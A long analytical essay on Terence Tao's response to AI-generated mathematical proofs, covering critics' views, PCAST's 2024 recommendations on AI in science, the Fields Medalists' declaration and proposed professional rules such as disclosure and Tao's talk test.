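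In August, Tao wrote that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain, and three months later they did. He expected people to need some time to digest the proof, but noted that they could at least ask Alpöge about it.

### The October release and "Math 2.0"

The digestion problem extends well beyond those three results. On October 6, OpenAI released manuscripts on 372 problems, which Yang-Hui He reports people called the "MathApocalypse". Goldberg stopped editing her essay to take in the release, and predicted that the results would turn out to be true. She was less sure whether the manuscripts contained any readable proofs that lead to understanding. Unlike Tao, she saw no advantage in companies holding solutions back, and wrote that mathematicians don't need to be "coddled".

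Three days later Tao gave a public lecture at Caltech. He had planned it more than a year before under the title "Machine Assisted Proof", but events since then had made the plan outdated, so he called it "Math 2.0". In the slides, *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), he explains why AI disrupted mathematics before most other professions. Experts agree on whether a proof is correct, and a computer can check it. Nobody has to run an experiment or collect data from the physical world. Mathematicians have also put an enormous amount of good literature online for models to learn from.

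Weinreich (2026) adds commercial reasons in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*. The public thinks mathematics is incredibly hard, so a machine that can do it seems able to do anything. Companies can also give theorems away without losing profits, because theorems have no immediate monetary value. These reasons plausibly explain why companies paid for AI to do mathematics, while Tao's account plausibly explains why AI could get good at it.

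Tao calls AI's abilities extremely jagged, "astounding in some directions, while inadequate in others". Someone with no special expertise can increasingly get a solution to an open problem by asking AI for it, but AI does much worse on subjective tasks or where data are scarce. He also says most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing, and that the supply of problems is infinite.

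Tao wants AI to do something other than race through famous problems. In his post about the lecture, he says the tools should sustain the mathematical community and the role of mathematical understanding in real-world applications. At Harvard in November, according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* (2026), he suggested using AI to summarize existing arguments, and to try one method on a thousand problems and see where it works. He compared mathematicians today to doctors who have only case studies, because a trial on that scale would take a thousand graduate students. The failures in such a trial would be as useful as the successes. His work with AlphaEvolve on 67 problems was a small step in this direction.

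### Could AI do the rest as well?

Tao's argument is weakest where it depends on AI being bad at the later stages. He concedes that AI will get considerably better at exposition. At Harvard he said it "still cannot write a good textbook", but several of the limits he described in early 2026 held for only a few months.

The Jacobian conjecture is an early test. Claude's counterexample is a few lines long, and Goldberg notes that anyone can check it but that it doesn't really teach anything. Tao then posted a "digestion" of it on his blog. Weinreich points out that, by Tao's own account, the digestion reported thoughts an AI had generated, and compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other. The novice can't lose both games but is only relaying moves.

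The comparison is clever but a little unfair. If Tao and his readers came away understanding the counterexample, that understanding counts, whoever explained it. The episode does suggest that AI can speed up digestion more than Tao's five stages imply. But AI can't do people's reading for them or make a whole field agree on what belongs in the textbook, and that part of his case looks firmer.

Tao quotes the geometer William Thurston, who wrote that mathematicians succeed when their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly". Thurston was stating a value, and a reader who cares only about answers has no reason to accept that anybody needs to understand a theorem once Lean has checked it.

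Understanding also has a practical defense. In a guest post on Tao's blog, *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) says that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't figure out what they need to know. This is convincing as long as people ask the questions and apply the answers. If AI learns to do both, people will need to defend human understanding for its own sake. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's remark that "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". People kept playing chess after the computer won because they enjoy it, but governments fund mathematics partly in the hope of practical benefits such as better cryptography.

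Tao's claim that good problems are running out also seems to conflict with his claim that mathematics is infinite, but both can be true. Anyone can write down a hard question, and Gauss dismissed Fermat's Last Theorem by saying he could easily produce many like it. Yet later attempts to prove it helped create algebraic number theory. Fruitful problems are hard but not hopeless, and identifying them may take decades of failed attempts.

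AI might also learn to find good questions. Yang-Hui He and his colleagues proposed a "Birch Test" for this. To pass, an AI must produce a conjecture without human steering, and the conjecture must be understandable to people and hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. Yang-Hui He reports that no major conjecture has passed. That supports Tao's view for now, but AI companies have put far more effort into answering questions than into asking them.

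### Avigad's optimism and Weinreich's refusal

Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon who works on formal proof, heard Tao's July lecture and thought its focus was too narrow. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) is uncomfortable with the suggestion that "AI for mathematics" means asking LLMs for proofs. That view leaves mathematicians to look for "a meaningful residue". AI also includes logical solvers, neural networks that find patterns in mathematical data, and tools for building shared libraries. He thinks the companies' rush to settle famous conjectures is "sucking the air out of the room". He worries less that AI will beat mathematicians at proofs than that scientists and engineers will go to AI for help instead of to mathematicians. He proposes that mathematicians help build the technology and hire the young people who already do.

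In an October guest post, *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026), he adds that mathematicians choose their own problems and can choose harder and bigger ones. His example is Bernhard Riemann's lecture on the foundations of geometry, which introduced ideas that Einstein needed decades later. No training method that rewards an AI for finished proofs could have scored that lecture, because its benefits were too diffuse and distant.

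Avigad and Tao disagree less than this suggests. Tao says in his essay that building theories matters at least as much as solving problems and needs its own analysis, and his thousand-problem experiments are the kind of work Avigad wants. Avigad's optimism is more comforting to people with secure jobs, though, and advice to think bigger doesn't help doctoral students much. Goldberg thinks it has become very difficult, and probably impossible, to find suitable problems for them, because next month's model may solve in minutes what would take a student four years.

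Weinreich wants mathematicians to stop using AI altogether. He argues that doing mathematics is an end in itself, much as an athlete's job is to play well, and that papers matter because they certify that somebody did the thinking. He doubts that digesting AI's proofs can replace that thinking. He says that people understand best what they have written up themselves, and that checking a flood of AI papers sounds boring. He also calls Tao a determinist, someone who assumes mathematicians will have to use AI to keep up.

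Tao does not appear to have replied. In his essay he partly anticipates the charge of determinism by saying that he is not asking readers to want capable AI or even to believe in it, only to consider what would follow. He also wants tight limits on AI in the training of young mathematicians. But he never seriously considers whether the profession could refuse the tools, so Weinreich has a point. Tao has the stronger argument on digestion, since he learned how Bourgain thought by reading his work.

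Refusal looks hard to carry out. Goldberg respects Weinreich's bravery but doesn't find it plausible that mathematicians could, or should, agree to give up a useful technology. Even if every university mathematician did, OpenAI would still have its agents. Weinreich's proposal for journals is easier to imagine. He would let anyone who shows that they understand a result as well as an author does become its co-owner, even after publication. This would reward the slow work that Tao thinks mathematicians undervalue.

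## What he asks of governments, AI companies and mathematicians

Like Weinreich's idea for journals, most of what Tao wants depends on other people agreeing to it. His efforts to persuade them began in government, three years before the dispute over the fluid equations.

Under Joe Biden, Tao was one of 28 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts that advises the US president. In May 2023 PCAST launched a working group on generative AI, led by Tao and Laura Greene, a physicist at Florida State University. Of the other seven members, three came from universities and four worked for companies that sell AI or the hardware it runs on: Bill Dally of NVIDIA, Lisa Su of AMD, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Phil Venables of Google Cloud.

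### From deepfakes to science

The group started with disinformation and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. It wanted to counter them without giving up free speech or the public's contact with elected officials, according to an announcement quoted in the forum post *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input*. The group asked the public how anyone could be certain that a photo came from its claimed source, and how to keep AI-generated noise from drowning out voters.

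On May 19 the council held a public meeting in San Diego, with three speakers on AI in science and three on its effects on society. The minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), summarize a field experiment by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University. She and her colleagues had an earlier version of ChatGPT write letters about guns, health and schools, and sent them to members of Congress and 7,200 state legislators. Few replied. In her other experiments, most people couldn't tell AI text from human text. She feared that people would eventually stop believing anything they read. She suggested that voters phone their representatives instead of emailing, even though AI can clone voices.

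One possible remedy is to attach to each image a record of where it came from. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in its submission to the group (CDT, 2023), called this a creative solution but warned against making it compulsory. A mandate would suppress lawful pictures by people who lack the tools, don't want to use them, or would be in danger if anyone traced the picture to them.

The working group's main report did not have to settle that argument, because Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, assigned other bodies to study fake content, national security, labor markets, education, intellectual property and criminal justice. Biden asked PCAST to report on AI's role in research on major social and global problems. The group had started with deepfakes, but PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024), which it produced, is about science. The experts listed in PCAST's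 slides still reflect the group's early interest. They include Hany Farid, a Berkeley specialist in detecting faked images, and people from the BBC, Adobe and Microsoft.

### Five recommendations

PCAST's first finding was that many researchers lack access to advanced AI models. The council recommended expanding and fully funding the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared public supply of computing, data and models. A federal task force had estimated that this would cost about $500 million a year for six years. When PCAST wrote, NAIRR was a small pilot with no dedicated money from Congress. The council also wanted NAIRR to support smaller models that cost less to run but are good enough for much research.

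The council also wanted researchers to have more access to federal data. Declassified satellite images, for example, could help predict wildfires. Many federal datasets contain personal information, so PCAST proposed limiting access to approved researchers, releasing anonymized versions, or adding controlled amounts of random noise. If every county's count of patients with some disease is off by a few, a researcher can still see the national pattern but can't as easily tell whether a particular person is in the data. PCAST acknowledged that none of these methods gives absolute privacy.

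PCAST's third recommendation was to fund projects that join universities, government laboratories and companies. Companies bring money and computing power, but PCAST warned that the partners must take care that market incentives "align with the public and scientific goals of the project". More than two years later, Tao and other Fields Medalists complained that market incentives in mathematics do not align with such goals.

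Fourth, PCAST suggested that agencies require grant applicants to file a plan for responsible AI use. Applicants would list risks such as biased or unrepeatable results and explain how people would supervise any automated step. Scientists already file similar plans for managing data, so this would be easy to add, though the plans could go unread.

The last recommendation was to experiment with ways for people and AI to work together, without trying to "maximize the amount of automation". PCAST called generative AI "far too unreliable" to run continuously without human oversight. It expected scientists to keep directing research, and thought they should. The claim about reliability now looks outdated in mathematics, where OpenAI's agents needed little human guidance to settle the Navier–Stokes problem. Better models don't refute the view that scientists should direct research, because that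 is a value judgment.

### What Tao said, and what the council said

All 28 members of the council share responsibility for the report, which the council accepted unanimously. Tao and Greene led the work, but not every sentence can be attributed to Tao. When they presented the report on April 23, 2024, Tao described what AI was doing for science and Greene went through the recommendations.

Tao said that "AI is already actually transforming pretty much every scientific discipline" (McKenzie, 2024, *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research*). His examples included a promising new antibiotic and parts of weather forecasting that AI had made up to a thousand times faster. AI had also predicted millions of new materials. Making and testing a material is expensive, so a program that shortens the list of candidates saves money even if most of its suggestions fail.

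Greene was more skeptical of that last example. PCAST's minutes, *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), record her saying that nobody in her field of physics believed DeepMind's discoveries would help identify new materials. Tao added that laboratory experiments are the final test.

He stated his own priorities most clearly when answering questions. He wanted AI paired with rigorous checking, and gave formal verification in mathematics as the model. He hoped NAIRR would eventually offer pretrained scientific models to researchers without much computing power. He also thought AI could help amateurs contribute to science, as he was already seeing in mathematics. These views fit his Lean projects and his London lecture, where he proposed public funding for lighter models.

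### After the order was revoked

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked Biden's AI order and the order governing Biden's PCAST. The report was only advice, so it could not be revoked, and parts of its program survived.

Zhang (2025), in *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science*, reports that the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan backed NAIRR and secure access to restricted federal data. It also proposed that federally funded researchers disclose the non-sensitive datasets their AI models use. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) added its own proposal for a financial market in which academics and startups could buy computing without signing long contracts. Zhang describes nothing in the Action Plan like PCAST's responsible-use plans. The administration also proposed cutting research divisions of the National Science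 Foundation (NSF), which runs NAIRR, by 40% to 75%, while seeking more money for AI within them.

In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations center for NAIRR and said the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects. The center will get $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, according to Bruch (2026). The task force's $500 million was for the whole resource, while the center mainly coordinates computing that others provide, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the center's funding is far short of the full funding PCAST wanted. NAIRR still has no permanent status in law, though MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties have reintroduced a bill to give it one.

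Tao's group deserves little of the credit for NAIRR. The task force had proposed it in 2023, and the pilot had been running for three months when PCAST reported. The report probably helped by adding the support of respected scientists, but it's hard to identify anything the government did because of it.

### Twenty-five medalists and the AI companies

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the Fields Medalists' declaration, was much angrier in tone. It is dated September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. In his introduction, Tao says the declaration grew out of a week of discussions and that he regrets not having had time to consult more widely.

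The signers object to AI companies using famous open problems as benchmarks for their models. They describe these problems as landmarks and lighthouses. Like Tao in his August essay, they fear that companies will collect solutions without the understanding that used to come with them, and that mass-producing "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

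They also complain that companies rush to announce results, leaving no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work, which raises questions of plagiarism. They see mathematics as an early case of a problem facing many professions, where years of training have produced understanding as well as a finished product, and AI can increasingly supply the product without the understanding.

Stanislav Smirnov, one of the signers, told the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊, *数学在被毁灭？*, 2026) that friends had compared mathematicians complaining about AI proofs to ditch diggers complaining about excavators. He replied that a better comparison is an archaeological dig, where an excavator is faster but may smash what the archaeologists came to find. He also found the companies' behavior understandable, since their models have become so strong that good tests are hard to find.

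The declaration makes no request, names no company and proposes no rule. It does not specify whether OpenAI should leave the remaining Millennium problems alone, wait until people already working on a problem have published, or go ahead as long as it supplies a readable proof. These options would restrict the company to very different degrees, and someone at OpenAI who agreed with all of the declaration would still not know which to choose. The vagueness probably made it easier to get 25 signatures in a week, but it also means that no company can be shown to have broken the declaration. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI released its manuscripts on 372 more problems.

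By September 18 the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). But some people may have found it awkward not to sign. An anonymous researcher told Coda Story that "the social pressure to agree with Terry Tao is really strong."

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist and one of Tao's co-authors on the Freiman–Ruzsa proof, did not sign it and published his reasons. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, predicted in Proofs and Prompts that the objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over thousands of pages and several decades, which no single mathematician can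 fully absorb. He says interpreting an AI's proof may also take many people, which he doesn't necessarily see as a flaw.

Nguyen is right that mathematicians already accept proofs that no one person understands, such as the classification of finite simple groups. But the people who wrote that proof had to understand their own parts, so there was a group who understood it from the start. Even so, specialists have spent decades since rewriting it, partly because they feared the knowledge would die with them. An AI proof comes without such a group, and if a company releases hundreds at once, many groups of people will have to learn them.

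### Rules for the profession

Mathematicians can at least set rules for themselves. "We don't have to passively accept changes", Tao told *New Scientist*, in remarks quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*. This is a partial answer to Weinreich, who called him a determinist.

The profession's most careful attempt so far is the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published on June 2, 2026. *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* reports that 16 researchers worked on it for eight months after a conference at Leiden University, and that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The researchers worry about unreliable papers, and journal editors were already complaining of a flood of plausible AI-generated proofs that turned out to be wrong. The researchers also ask whether AI companies have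 the field's best interests in mind, according to press coverage quoted in New Savanna (2026).

Tao singles out four of its recommendations: authors should disclose their use of AI, reviewers should get more help, authorship should stay human, and people whose work an AI draws on should get credit.

A journal can easily require disclosure by adding a question to its submission form, but an editor can't tell whether a well-written lemma came from a person or from Claude. The rule will work mainly on honest authors, and only if admitting to AI use doesn't hurt a paper's chances of acceptance.

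Helping reviewers requires money or credit more than enforcement. Universities could count refereeing toward promotion, and journals could leave the first screening to AI. This is the most practical of the four because it can help even if nobody catches people who cheat.

A journal can enforce human authorship by refusing to list a model as an author. But a person who types one prompt can still claim the result as their own, so the rule means little unless authorship requires something more. The rule also doesn't apply to a company that posts proofs on its own website.

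Attribution is the hardest of these. The First Proof referees were experts on the exact problems being solved, which is why they caught AI solutions that used earlier work without credit. Most papers don't get such expert referees. Before releasing a proof, a company could search the literature for close matches, and it is far better placed to do this than a referee.

### The talk test and other proposals

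Tao adds his own rule that authors shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear expert-level talk on it. This would tie human authorship to understanding the result. An AI can write the slides, but authors who don't understand the result would find it hard to answer specialists' questions for an hour.

No journal could make every author give a talk, though an editor could ask for one when a paper looks suspicious, and hiring committees already ask for them. Online, people would follow the rule only to avoid shame. The rule could also have blocked Alpöge's Riemann proof, which came out only as Lean code. If Alpöge couldn't yet have explained it to experts, one of the most wanted theorems in mathematics would have stayed unpublished even after a computer had checked it. A sensible version of Tao's rule would let people announce such a result but not claim a finished paper until somebody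 can explain it.

The rule is also hard to reconcile with Tao's hopes for amateurs. An undergraduate who gets a correct proof from a chatbot may not be able to defend it to experts. The student could look for a co-author who can, much as contributors to the Equational Theories Project relied on one another, but experts willing to do this are already scarce.

Tao also proposes labeling some open problems "analysis-required", meaning that a bare answer isn't enough. A site like Bloom's could enforce this in a small way by refusing to mark such a problem solved until someone supplies the analysis, but it couldn't stop a company from announcing the answer anyway. The label would probably work best with companies that want mathematicians' goodwill.

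Tao wants tight limits on students' use of AI. In 2024 he told PCAST that AI could be a useful learning tool and that universities needed to teach students to use it responsibly. These positions are compatible, since a student can ask an AI to explain one lemma and still have to prove the next alone. Departments can enforce limits with supervised exams and oral questions, but they can't constantly supervise a doctoral student for four years. At the same PCAST meeting, the physicist Saul Perlmutter described courses in which students solve a problem with AI and then find out which traps they fell into. Such courses don't depend on detecting forbidden AI use, though they teach students to judge proofs more than to find them.

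All these rules are hard to enforce against AI companies. Universities, journals and funding agencies have some power over academics, who need jobs, publications and grants from them, but an AI company needs none of these. PCAST's responsible-use plans would have been enforceable because an agency can refuse funding, but only against people who apply for it.

### AI beyond mathematics

In a March 2026 paper on AI more broadly, Tanya Klowden and Tao argue that its development must stay centered on human needs. They present AI as a continuation of the tools people have long used to create, organize and share ideas. They also acknowledge that it consumes resources and may replace skilled workers.

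The comparison with earlier tools is reassuring only if people find new work, as Tao says mathematicians did when computers took over their calculations. At PCAST's 2023 meeting, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu said that since about 1980 digital technology has automated many office and factory tasks without creating new ones for the workers who lost them, and that the real earnings of less educated groups have fallen. Both accounts can be true, because mathematicians were a small, highly educated group who could choose their next problem, and most workers can't do that. The history of mathematics is therefore not enough to support the broader claim that AI resembles earlier tools.

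Acemoglu also wanted AI that complements people, but he thought the industry was heading the other way and that only "a significant regulatory shock" would change that. Tao has mostly relied on persuasion. That suits a small profession with shared values, but it seems a weak way to influence companies that can earn more by replacing workers than by helping them.

Tao has moved somewhat closer to Harris on resources. Harris had complained that Tao's *Notices* article never mentioned energy. PCAST listed energy use among AI's problems in 2024, and Greene told the council that smaller models and shared computing would probably reduce it. Harris's energy labels would be a modest next step, since they would at least show mathematicians how much energy a proof had used.
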